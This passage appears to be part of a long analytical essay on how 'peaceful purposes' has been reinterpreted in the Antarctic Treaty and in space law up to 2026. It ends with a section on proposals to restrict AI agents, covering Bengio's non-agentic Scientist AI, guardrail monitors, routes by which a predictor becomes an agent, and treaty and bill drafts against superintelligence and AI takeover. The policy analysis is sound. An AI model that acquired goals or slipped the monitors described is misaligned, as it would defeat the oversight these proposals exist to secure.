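That may explain some of the later statements, but it fits the earlier history less well. The Soviet Union gave up its campaign against spy satellites after it acquired its own. Japan relaxed its rule when its navy wanted to use a satellite, and again when the government wanted to photograph North Korea. India came to defend military satellites as it acquired useful ones. In each case the government changed its reading once it had, or wanted, something the old reading would have forbidden. Rivalry gave these governments reasons to want satellites,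 but they would have had a motive to reinterpret "peaceful" even if no rival had done so first.

Whatever the cause, the change affects new agreements more than the old one. A treaty's words take their ordinary meaning, and diplomats have now used "peaceful" for decades to describe space programmes that are largely military. A government that wanted to keep armed forces out of a new place could no longer rely on the word alone, as many delegations thought they could in 1958. The Russian and Chinese draft instead names weapons and bans states from placing them in space.

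## 1961–2026: What inspection has and has not kept out of Antarctica

New Zealand was the first government to use the Antarctic Treaty's right of inspection, when it visited two American stations in 1963. The United States inspected several stations in 1964, including two Soviet ones. According to CSIS, Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded the American team that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and told it to keep relations that way.

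### How an inspection runs

Of the treaty's 58 members, only the 29 "consultative parties", which have a vote at its annual meeting, may send inspectors. A member needs the consent of all 29 to join them. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026), the parties who met in Hiroshima that May could not agree to give Canada, Belarus or Türkiye this status. Belarus therefore may not send inspectors, although its own station is open to inspection and Australia inspected it in 2020.

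Before an inspection, a government tells the other parties who its observers are, but it need not say where they are going. The team reads earlier inspection reports and whatever the host has filed on the Electronic Information Exchange System, a website where parties announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel. The parties have agreed on checklists, but inspectors may ignore them or ask other questions.

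Getting there is harder. France pointed to the cost of ships and aircraft, which many countries do not have, in the ATCM's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), a survey of nine governments and an environmental coalition for the annual meeting. Some countries therefore join another country's team. Inspectors often travel with armed forces. An air force C-17 supported Australia's 2020 inspections, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*, and a Royal Navy icebreaker carried a British, Peruvian and Australian team in 2005. Checks on the ban therefore depend partly on the treaty's permission for military personnel and equipment.

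An inspection team has no legal duty to warn the station it will visit, but it usually does. Press and McGee say this is for the inspectors' safety. An American team in 2020 gave about 36 hours' notice. A station's staff could not dismantle a radar in that time, but they could easily delete files or retune a receiver.

The inspecting government then writes a report. In 2020 Australia let the governments it had inspected comment on a draft before sending the final version to all parties, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast*. Governments normally publish these reports, though the annual meeting that discusses them is closed to the press. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, reports that the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out in less than a month, possibly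 the fastest release ever. Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for more openness.

### The American inspections of 2020 and 2026

The American inspection of 2020 is unusually well documented because its leader, William Muntean, later described it for CSIS. His team included national security officials from the State Department and the Coast Guard, and specialists in polar science and the environment. They visited the South Korean station Jang Bogo, the Italian station Mario Zucchelli and its unfinished runway, a protected area, and the Chinese station later named Qinling, which was under construction on Inexpressible Island. The Americans did not tell New Zealand, which claims this part of Antarctica, that they were coming.

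Some of their reasons were practical. American aircraft that could not land at McMurdo in bad weather might use the Italian runway instead of flying back to New Zealand. The team also worried that McMurdo would have to rescue people from the newer stations, so it urged the Chinese to communicate more with their neighbours.

The inspectors had full access to all three stations. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, though the Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel. They reported no violation of the peaceful-purposes rule. Their strongest recommendation to China was to submit a final environmental evaluation, which it did in October 2021. Australian inspectors had also visited the Chinese site the same summer, on 5 January 2020.

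The United States did not inspect again until January 2026. A team that included Defense Department staff then spent five days at Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, on the coast of East Antarctica, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The State Department told the newsletter China Decoded that it wanted to check compliance with the bans on military use and economic activity such as mining. Russia's station there, Progress, opened in 1989. The 2017 survey listed it as never inspected, so this may have been its first inspection.

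Japan's summary of the Hiroshima meeting records that the parties "welcomed" the American report. The meeting works by consensus, and China and Russia would probably have objected to this wording if the United States had used the report to accuse them of running military bases. We can infer little from the wording about subtler suspicions.

### What follows a bad report

If inspectors found a missile, no international authority could order its removal. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* explains that the treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires but no body to oversee compliance. The International Court of Justice can rule only if every country in the dispute consents.

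Follow-up is weak even on small matters. In 2014 nine countries, led by Britain, reviewed ten years of inspection reports and suggested improvements. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*, describes how the plan failed. Some governments said that having to report how they had answered criticism would infringe their sovereignty. Even proposals on fire alarms and waste water failed. The meeting agreed on almost nothing except a searchable archive of reports.

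In the 2017 survey, Argentina still maintained that an inspection report expresses only the opinion of the government that wrote it. Norway suggested a formal review of how states respond to breaches, as distinct from ordinary advice. This was sensible because a government can reasonably reject such advice but not a finding that it has broken the treaty.

A public accusation may not lead to action either. The South African news site Daily Maverick reports that Jim Risch, chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, accused Russia of violating international law by surveying for oil and gas in Antarctica. It was the first public American criticism of the surveys, but officials seemed unsure which agreement Russia had broken and had no evident plan to respond.

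In practice, the penalty for a violation is exposure. That should deter governments fairly strongly from building a missile base, which none would want to defend in public, but it is a much weaker deterrent to installing equipment that the owner can plausibly describe as scientific.

### Inspections by the numbers

The treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections by early 2024, the latest in 2020, according to CSIS. At least three others have taken place. Australia inspected two French-run stations and a French ship in December 2023, France inspected the area around Australia's Casey station the same summer, as Polar Journal reported, and the United States carried out an inspection in the Larsemann Hills in 2026. That makes at least 63 in 65 years, or about one a year.

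The figures below come from CSIS, except for Australia's, which is from the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.

| State | Inspections | Details |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 or 17 | The most of any state |
| Australia | 12 | The latest in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | Covered 138 sites, also the most of any state |
| Russia | 2 | Both in 2012, jointly with the United States |
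| China | 2 | In 1990 and 2015 |

The total number of American inspections is uncertain. Muntean gave it as 17 in a 2024 CSIS account, but in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026) he called the January 2026 inspection the sixteenth. The difference probably comes from how he counted joint or divided trips.

The number of countries conducting inspections rose from 12 in the treaty's first three decades to 22 in the next three. But the states that claim territory tend to inspect the parts they claim. Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else, and Britain has done so only twice.

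Coverage is therefore uneven. Thirty countries had 76 stations in Antarctica in 2020, 40 of them open all year. In the decade covered by the 2014 review, inspectors from 15 countries visited more than 50 stations, including most of the main ones. Yet the 2017 survey listed at least 35 facilities that nobody had inspected since 1998, and it recorded no inspection at all for most of them. Many were small summer camps or disused stations, but the list included Mirny, a year-round Russian station last inspected in 1994, and Kunlun, a Chinese summer station on the high inland ice. France's Dumont d'Urville station, also on the list, went nearly thirty years without an inspection until Australians inspected it in 2023.

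Press and McGee suggest more inspection from the air, which would help governments with few ships. Australia has already used aircraft to observe two Russian stations. Aerial photographs would show new runways and antennas, but probably not what the antennas were for.

### The military record

No published inspection is known to have found a military base, military manoeuvres or a weapons test. In *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, Szpak (2025) calls Antarctica one of the most demilitarised regions in the world, despite thinking the treaty's enforcement is too weak.

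That is good evidence about bases and fortifications, which are large and need many supplies. It is weaker evidence about intelligence and communications, partly because of who does the inspecting. Since the parties adopted an environmental protocol in 1991, inspections have dealt mostly with matters such as fuel, waste and wildlife. Governments in the 2017 survey said inspection teams should have many skills, including environmental law, heritage and first aid, but none mentioned signals intelligence or military electronics. CSIS noted in 2024 that only one of the two American inspections since 2013 had included national security officials.

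Soldiers are common in Antarctica. Szpak lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, New Zealand, Russia and the United States among the countries that use them to support research. The American operation is called Deep Freeze. Its icebreaker, the *Polar Star*, spent 55 days south of the Antarctic Circle in the 2026 season, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026).

Governments are supposed to report such personnel and equipment in advance. Szpak says that most do, citing the 2024–2025 reports of Brazil, India, Japan and Peru. But CSIS found in 2024 that only ten of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years, and that almost none reported the required information on military personnel and equipment. China filed nothing from 2017 to 2022. CSIS's finding is more persuasive as a general picture because it relies on the secretariat's account,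 whereas Szpak gives selected examples. The parties who met in Hiroshima adopted a resolution asking one another to "redouble efforts" to use the reporting system.

Advance notice covers far more of Antarctica than inspectors can. But if a country leaves the military section of its report blank, other governments cannot tell whether it sent no soldiers, forgot to list them or hid them.

### Antennas that can serve armies

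Most of the current suspicion concerns equipment for satellites. Many satellites that observe the Earth pass close to both poles on every orbit, so a station far to the south can download their data more often than one near the equator. Navigation systems such as the American GPS and the Chinese BeiDou use reference stations, which are receivers at precisely known locations. Operators can compare the position a receiver calculates from the satellites' signals with its known position, then send other users a correction for the error. The correction helps fishing boats navigate and can also help missiles hit their targets.

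The most specific allegations concern China. Szpak cites Anne-Marie Brady, a New Zealand political scientist, who found that specialists from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) helped build a pier and a high-frequency radar at Zhongshan station in the 2007–2008 season. A PLA logistics expert reportedly supported BeiDou in Antarctica in 2013–2014. People in China wrote openly about this work, but China left it out of its reports to the treaty parties. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, notes that four Chinese stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou. It also repeats a CSIS assessment that Qinling's planned satellite ground station might intercept Australian and New Zealand signals and collect data from rocket launches there.

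These claims vary in strength. If Brady is right about Zhongshan, China broke its duty to report, whether or not the radar was allowed. The concern about Qinling is based on what its location makes possible rather than on anything observed there. Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told China Decoded that the American government believed China had undeclared soldiers and probably intelligence officers at its bases, but he gave no evidence.

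Inspection has not settled these questions. American and Russian inspectors visited Zhongshan in 2012, and the Americans returned in 2026. The Americans also saw Qinling in 2020, but it did not open until 2024, so they could not have watched a finished ground station at work. Even a working receiver that downloads weather data looks much the same whoever uses the data.

Western analysts also suspect that Russia's ground equipment for satellite navigation helps it track missiles, and Szpak mentions Indian facilities with possible military uses. The Wilson Center calls such operations, if they exist, a direct violation of the treaty.

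But the same question applies to some Western equipment. CSIS recommends that the United States review the Antarctic infrastructure of GPS and Europe's Galileo as well as the Russian and Chinese systems. Norway's Troll station has a Galileo receiver and a commercial satellite ground station. The Norwegian journalist Bård Wormdal argued in a 2011 book that armed forces used data from Norway's polar ground stations. Galileo serves civilians, but it also has an encrypted signal for government users. If a BeiDou receiver is a military measure because the PLA benefits from it, a Galileo or GPS receiver probably is too.

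The governments concerned mostly respond by calling their work peaceful. When Qinling opened, China's foreign ministry said it would contribute to science and "help advance peace and sustainable development in the region", which does not address the specific claims about the PLA. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* acknowledges that Russia regularly briefs the other parties on its Antarctic operations. The United States presents its own forces as guardians of the treaty. Boan (2026), in *READOUT*, a Navy account of an admiral's visit to McMurdo, says they work to "safeguard national security interests" by keeping the continent peaceful. Other governments might reasonably find that phrase less reassuring than a plain description of logistics work such as delivering fuel.

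### A different kind of drift

None of these governments is known to argue that military work is allowed in Antarctica as long as it is not aggressive. The non-military reading is still the accepted one. The permission for scientific research has come under strain instead, because a government can describe equipment with military uses as scientific and leave other governments to prove otherwise.

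Article I has no test for such cases, so a strict interpreter could ask whether a facility would exist if no army wanted it. A weather receiver would pass, and a station that existed only to track foreign missiles would fail. A BeiDou or GPS reference station is harder to classify, because the overall system serves armies while the receiver does the same job for every user. Governments have little incentive to settle the question, since several of the most active ones have equipment that a strict test might ban.

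Szpak (2025), in *Antarctica and U.S. Policy*, paraphrases Article I as allowing military personnel and equipment for "non-aggressive purposes", where the treaty says "peaceful". This is a small sign that the reading used in space could spread to Antarctica, but it is probably just loose wording, since the next example Szpak gives is scientific research.

### Why the ban has held

The simplest explanation is that nobody has badly wanted to put forces in Antarctica. In 1958 American officials knew of no likely military use for the continent, which is still remote and expensive to supply. The Moon has a weaker peaceful-purposes clause, and nobody has ever carried out an inspection there, yet it has no military bases either, presumably because they would cost a great deal and achieve little.

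This explanation also fits where the strain has appeared. Satellites gave Antarctica a military value it lacked in 1959, and most of the disputed equipment serves satellites. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, names rivalry with the United States in space as a main reason for China's interest in the region.

The Antarctic Treaty's wording probably affects how governments behave when they do want something military in Antarctica, which the continent's low military value cannot explain. A government that wants a military receiver there cannot easily redefine "peaceful", as the United States did for its spy satellites, because Article I also bans military measures. It has to call the receiver scientific or keep quiet about the army's role. China's incomplete reports could be an example, although its officials may just have been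 careless, as many others were.

China's reports could help decide between these possibilities. If they list the PLA's pilots and mechanics but omit its navigation specialists, that would suggest that Chinese officials see the specialists as a problem under the treaty. If they omit everyone, carelessness is more likely.

The case for inspection is harder to judge. The Modern War Institute argues that the United States deters militarisation through access and inspection, not force. But CSIS counts only 13 inspections before 1985, and the ban held even though the superpowers distrusted each other far more then than most parties do now. Rare inspections can still deter, because a government planning a secret base cannot know when inspectors will come. They also reassure governments that might otherwise suspect their rivals of militarising and do the same.

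The best evidence for deterrence would be a document showing that a defence ministry dropped an Antarctic project because inspectors might find it. Inspectors could also check whether stations that nobody had visited before have more questionable equipment than those already inspected. Clean reports alone cannot show that inspection works, because inspectors would also file them if no government wanted to cheat.

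The claimants' interests may also matter. Australia or Chile has more reason than most countries to object to a foreign base in the sector it claims, and claimants do much of the inspecting there. Yet Zhongshan's location in the Australian sector did not prevent the radar. Argentina and Chile also rely on soldiers for their own Antarctic work, so these claimants have reason to keep the exemption for military personnel generous.

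Marie Byrd Land in West Antarctica could test this explanation, because no state claims most of it. China has proposed a sixth station there, and Russia plans to reopen its Russkaya station and build another with an airfield. CIMSEC's *Increase Collaboration with South America to Protect U.S. Antarctic Interests* points out that such cooperation is neither unusual nor prohibited. If the claimants have been sustaining the ban, equipment with military uses should appear more readily in Marie Byrd Land than in claimed sectors. The area is also very hard for inspectors to reach, so a fair test would compare it with a remote station in a claimed sector. Kunlun, in the Australian sector, would suit this comparison, but neither Australian nor American inspectors have listed it among the stations they have visited since 2017.

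## 2019–2026: From military satellites to acknowledged weapons in orbit

By 2018 most governments accepted military satellites, but many still hoped to keep weapons out of orbit. The Outer Space Treaty was little help, because Article IV bans only weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Over the next few years several governments prepared to fight over the satellites themselves, and in September 2026 the United States announced that it had weapons in orbit.

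### Plans to defend satellites

In 2019 the United States created the Space Force, its first new military service in more than seventy years. The service's doctrine of June 2020 acknowledged, "in keeping with international law", that the use of space is for peaceful purposes. An article in War on the Rocks argues that international law imposes no general duty to use space peacefully, except on celestial bodies. Whether or not such a duty exists, the acknowledgment did not restrict the Space Force, since on the American reading a force can prepare for war in space and still be using space peacefully.

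France was more specific about what it might do. In July 2019 Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, presented a strategy of "active defence". France would equip satellites, including small patrol craft, with high-powered lasers and use them against "those who come too close", as Persoz recounts. Parly insisted that this was self-defence, not an offensive strategy. In June 2021 NATO recognised that an incident in space could trigger its members' commitment to defend one another.

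Some governments also tried to restrict tests that destroy satellites with missiles. In November 2021 Russia conducted such a test, and the debris endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members. The following April the United States pledged not to conduct these tests. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, with China and Russia voting against. A ban on these tests avoids the argument over what "peaceful" means, because it prohibits an act that other countries can detect from the debris. But it leaves much else unrestricted, including jammers and any weapon a state keeps in orbit without firing.

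### The alleged nuclear weapon

In early 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. That April the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty. Russia vetoed it and China abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026).

Despite the veto, Article IV still forbids Russia to station a nuclear weapon in space. But it doesn't forbid a state to develop such a weapon on the ground, and nobody has a right to inspect a satellite before launch. If the accusation was true, Russia could prepare to break the treaty's clearest rule about orbit without yet breaking it, and other governments would have to rely on their own intelligence to detect the preparations.

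### The announcement of September 2026

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, told a conference near Washington that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", which could protect "the joint force" (the American armed services acting together) from "hostile adversary action". *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that he declined to elaborate in an on-stage conversation afterwards, saying the phrase "was very well thought out".

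The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons could defend American forces "against space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association infers that the Pentagon might use them both to protect its own satellites and to disable another country's satellites when those support fighting on Earth. CNN reported that week that Russia had given Iran this kind of support, sharing intelligence from satellites before a missile attack in March on an American base in Saudi Arabia. The attack wounded twelve Americans and destroyed a radar aircraft.

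Neither official disclosed what the weapons were, how they worked, or whether they were meant for targets in space or on the ground. The Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons*, by two space security specialists, suggests they are jammers or spoofers (which transmit false signals). This is plausible but still a guess, based on the Space Force's policy, in place for several years, of avoiding attacks that create debris.

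"Space control" is a broad term. In Space Force doctrine it covers offensive and defensive action, whether by manoeuvring spacecraft, by electromagnetic means such as jamming, or by cyberattack. It excludes satellites that only support other military operations, such as those that guide bombs.

The word "weapons" was new, but the hardware Meink described may have been in orbit for some time under a milder name. American officials had previously spoken of space systems with potential "counterspace" capabilities, meaning the ability to interfere with other countries' use of space. In 1962 a government committee had similarly advised officials to avoid the word "reconnaissance".

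Meink justified the weapons by pointing to China and Russia, which he said had been developing space weapons for more than a decade. Schiess said "it was time" to admit that the US had them. *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit* (Novelly, 2026) attributes the decision to Russian and Chinese advances. Schiess also said, "Our aim is deterrence" (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*).

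Deterrence explains why the United States would announce the weapons, since they can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about them. It explains less well why the United States refuses to describe them. *The dilemma of space weaponization* (Lele, 2026) gives the official argument that details would spoil the element of surprise. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Smith that the Space Force may also want recognition as a fighting service, not just as support for the other services.

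### The Russian and Chinese responses

Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, accused Washington of ignoring the "catastrophic consequences for humanity" of a war in orbit. China's foreign ministry said the United States was "preparing for war in outer space", according to *US confirms it has deployed weapons into space* (Holmes, 2026). The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China opposed any attempt to weaponise space. *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, reports both governments' complaints. Despite its title, the only other critics it names are an astronomer and a scholar in Nairobi.

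China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021. The Secure World Foundation reports that specialists believe both countries have jammers in orbit. In March 2025 an American general accused China of "practicing dogfighting", meaning manoeuvring satellites around one another at close range. China also has a reusable space plane. Randolph (2026), in *The U.S. has weapons in space*, compares it to the American X-37B and thinks it could capture another country's spacecraft. Some of these accusations come from American officials with an interest in making them, but the missile tests are beyond dispute, and the United States has conducted such tests too.

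Randolph also reports that Russia called for the "complete demilitarization of space". Taken literally, that would require Russia to give up its own military satellites, and it goes well beyond the draft treaty Russia and China had been promoting since 2008. The draft would have allowed military satellites and let a state keep an anti-satellite missile on the ground, as long as the state did not use it to threaten or attack anyone.

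Russia had long argued that the United States and its allies opposed a ban on weapons in space because they planned to put weapons there. The announcement does not prove that this was their reason, but it makes the accusation harder to dismiss.

### What the law allows

Most legal commentators agreed afterwards that the weapons were lawful. Alexander Simmonds, a space lawyer at the University of Dundee, wrote two days after the speech that placing a weapon in orbit "is not inherently unlawful". In *Space weapon deployment could signal ‘watering down’ of law*, he treats Article III as more relevant than Article IV because Article III subjects any use of the weapon to the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. The Secure World Foundation likewise distinguishes the weapon's presence, which the treaty permits, from its use, which the Charter's ban on force may prohibit. The Arms Control Association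 agrees that the treaty bans only nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, but notes that the preamble emphasises peaceful purposes.

Simmonds adds a limit from Article IX, which requires "due regard" for other parties' interests. A state that fires a weapon in space must therefore act proportionately and avoid harming countries that are not its enemies. This could matter even for a jammer, because many commercial satellites serve customers in several countries. A state that jams one to block an enemy army's communications may also cut off hospitals in a neutral country.

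The peaceful-purposes clause does not apply in orbit, so these assessments do not depend on a loose definition of "peaceful". Even a lawyer who reads "peaceful" as "non-military" on the Moon could agree with all of them.

The announcement therefore weakened an informal restraint without stretching the treaty's text. Lele distinguishes militarisation, in which satellites support armed forces, from weaponisation, in which states build or deploy the means to threaten or destroy one another's satellites. Governments had broadly accepted militarisation, but until September no major power had openly admitted to having weapons in orbit. Delegates had drawn much the same line in the talks before the Russian and Chinese draft, describing peaceful use as allowing military uses but not weapons.

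That line was never binding. In 2014 the General Assembly passed a resolution against being the first to place weapons in space, by 126 votes to 4 with 46 abstentions. The United States showed little interest in it, which Lele considers a missed opportunity. Lele treats the resolution and the draft treaty as one, but they were separate. The resolution was only a recommendation, so American support would probably have delayed the weapons at most, as Lele partly concedes.

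### What the non-aggressive reading still forbids

Mercado (2025), writing in a Harvard law journal, describes the non-aggressive reading as the general consensus among scholars and spacefaring states. Mercado says this reading has the advantage of avoiding a clash with the UN Charter, which permits self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council. That advantage seems small to me, because states can agree to keep weapons out of a place without giving up their right to defend themselves, as the parties to the Antarctic Treaty did.

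Under the non-aggressive reading, a state may station any weapon in orbit except weapons of mass destruction, and it breaks no rule until it threatens or uses unlawful force. An inspector could not establish a violation by examining the weapon, because the violation would depend on a later decision to fire it.

Persoz warned in 2023 that states could loosen even this remaining limit by narrowing what counts as a "use of force" or widening what counts as "self-defence".

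The first already had some support. A UN working group on threats in space, which the General Assembly set up at Britain's initiative, met in 2022 but did not agree on what counts as a use of force there. Some participants suggested discussing "undesirable acts" that fall below that threshold. Persoz notes that the chair's summary of the debate on existing law does not contain the word "peaceful". If jamming falls below the threshold, the non-aggressive reading does not cover it, whoever starts it.

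France's "active defence" is Persoz's main example of the second. Article 51 of the Charter refers to an armed attack, and a satellite that comes close has not attacked anything. Persoz finds that in the Charter's early decades most states and lawyers thought Article 51 ruled out striking first. A minority accepted a narrow exception when the need to act was so instant and overwhelming that it left no time to deliberate. France's plan tends towards the much broader doctrine that the Bush administration adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which allows force to prevent hostile acts that may come later. Persoz sees the same tendency in the American space policy of 2020, in which the United States promised to "deter, counter, and defeat" threats to its national interests and those of its allies.

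Persoz may read too much into the French plan. A laser that only dazzled a camera for a few minutes might not count as force, so France would not need to invoke self-defence. But that would be an example of the first kind of loosening, so the worry would largely remain.

The table compares what the non-aggressive reading permits under a strict and a broad view of self-defence.

| Act in orbit | Self-defence requires an armed attack | Self-defence covers expected threats |
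|---|---|---|
| Stationing a jammer or a conventional missile | Allowed | Allowed |
| Destroying a satellite because it has come too close | Forbidden | Arguably allowed |
| Disabling a third country's satellite that helps an enemy aim missiles | Doubtful | Easier to defend |
| Destroying a rival's satellite without any threat from it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The third row is close to what Schiess seemed to have in mind. Suppose the United States had disabled the Russian satellites that reportedly helped Iran. Russia itself had not attacked the base. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, and passing on satellite intelligence looks like a lesser form of help. The United States and Israel had also started the war with Iran, so Washington's claim of self-defence would have been open to dispute. An American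 lawyer would need a fairly broad reading of self-defence to justify the strike.

Both American officials used broader terms than the Charter does. "Hostile adversary action" could include acts other than armed attacks, and a "space-enabled attack" could include one in which the satellite's owner takes no direct part. But both phrases come from speeches, and the United States could still apply the Charter's stricter test when deciding whether to fire. So far the phrases are consistent with Persoz's prediction but do not confirm it.

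### Interceptors and the debate since September

The United States may find it harder to stay vague about its next weapons in orbit. Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to include space-based interceptors. Meink said in September that the programme had gone from first contract to flight-ready hardware in under a year. Xinhua cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the system's space-based parts could cost up to $542 billion over twenty years.

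The United States can describe an interceptor as purely defensive because it stops missiles launched by others. But an interceptor that can hit a missile above the atmosphere could probably also hit a satellite in low orbit. The non-aggressive reading would let the United States station thousands of these interceptors, and other governments would have to trust its account of their purpose.

By the autumn, some American specialists were discussing how to use such weapons. In October, Bingen (2026) argued in *Space Superiority and the Military Tools to Secure It* that the United States needs credible military options against adversaries' use of space and should integrate them into its other operations. In November, in *The United States Has Space Weapons*, King (2026) urged American leaders to shape space warfare actively and look beyond the current legal framework.

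Samson expects China and Russia to cite the announcement either as proof of American bad behaviour or as a justification for their own offensive programmes. Lele thinks both countries may soon put weapons in orbit, if they have not already, and are unlikely to keep pressing for their draft treaty. The proposal to allow military satellites but ban weapons would then lose the two governments that had done most to promote it.

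## 2025–2026: Proposals to restrict AI agents and exempt non-agentic AI

Governments put "peaceful" into the Outer Space Treaty without agreeing on what it meant. An exemption for "non-agentic" AI would have a similar problem today. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI.

In February 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed a detailed plan for Scientist AI, a powerful AI without agency, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). That June, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

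### How Scientist AI would work

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. A user supplies a question and a possible answer, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true.

The inference machine averages over all theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data well and are short. Suppose two theories explain the trial results of a new drug equally well, but one takes three more bits to write down. If each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, the shorter theory counts eight times as much. If the shorter theory implies a 2% risk of liver damage and the longer one implies 38%, a Scientist AI would answer 6%, the weighted average. A system that settled on the likelier theory would answer 2%, without showing that the theories disagree.

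A Scientist AI would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether the sentence is true. A language model learns to predict text, including lies and mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues argue that this leaves the system no choice of answer, because its data and theories imply one correct probability for each question. An answer slanted to influence the reader would therefore be an error. The argument holds exactly only for a perfectly trained system. A real one would approximate the correct probability with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried such methods at the scale of the leading models.

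In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would further train an existing leading model to act as a guardrail that estimates the harm another AI's proposed action could cause, so that the operator can block it. But the existing model would have learned from human text, and they regard imitating humans as one way that AI acquires goals. The first systems for which developers claim a Scientist AI exemption might therefore be modified versions of the models that the exemption's drafters wanted to restrict.

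### What agency consists of

Bengio and colleagues break agency down into three properties, each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so its power to change the world.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome in the world over another.

A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves that help it win. A program that classifies medical scans is not goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. A language model that has learned only to predict text has no goals of its own either, but companies usually then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which makes it goal-directed.

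The definition of goal-directedness covers some systems that few people would call agents. Under it, a classifier has a preference if its developers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. The makers of a cancer-screening tool might do this because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and their tool would then be slightly goal-directed.

Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would have almost no affordances (ways to act on the world) because it could only report probabilities. Bengio and colleagues think that removing any one of these three properties would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. They limit both goals and affordances in case one of the limits fails.

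By the same reasoning, an AI that drives a car may be safe even though it is an agent, because its knowledge covers little except driving. A rule against all agents would restrict some fairly harmless systems.

### How a predictor can become an agent

The simplest route is for someone to deliberately write software that queries the predictor for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, takes that action, and includes the result in the next query. The predictor still only estimates probabilities, but the software supplies the goal and the actions, so the combination has all three properties.

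A user could also do this by accident. A shop owner might connect a forecasting service to a program that orders stock automatically and reports the sales back, and only later notice that no employee was making the decisions.

Agency could also arise in the predictor itself. Its answers affect the world because people act on them. If training rewarded long-run accuracy, the predictor could learn to give answers that make the world more predictable, which would amount to having a goal. A fixed training objective that does not depend on what happens after the system answers is meant to remove that incentive.

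Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank is sound, the bank survives. Either forecast would be correct, so a system built only to be accurate in effect chooses what happens. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. That removes the choice, but the forecast would then leave out the effect of its own publication.

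They also propose using one Scientist AI to check the questions and answers of another, and withholding any answer that seems too likely to cause harm. But they do not expect technical measures to be enough, and they also call for legislation and international treaties. They expect their design to stay non-agentic but accept that how agency might emerge needs more research.

### What the proposed restrictions permit

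In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute is a non-profit that considers a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of an AI takeover.

The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is quite low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI, presumably including agents.

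In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on training and asks when governments should raise it. Finke recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing it. The cap would then rise in stages as developers or governments met those conditions. A state could leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

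In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a bill in Britain has the same aim. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

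The Act would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, after which companies would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

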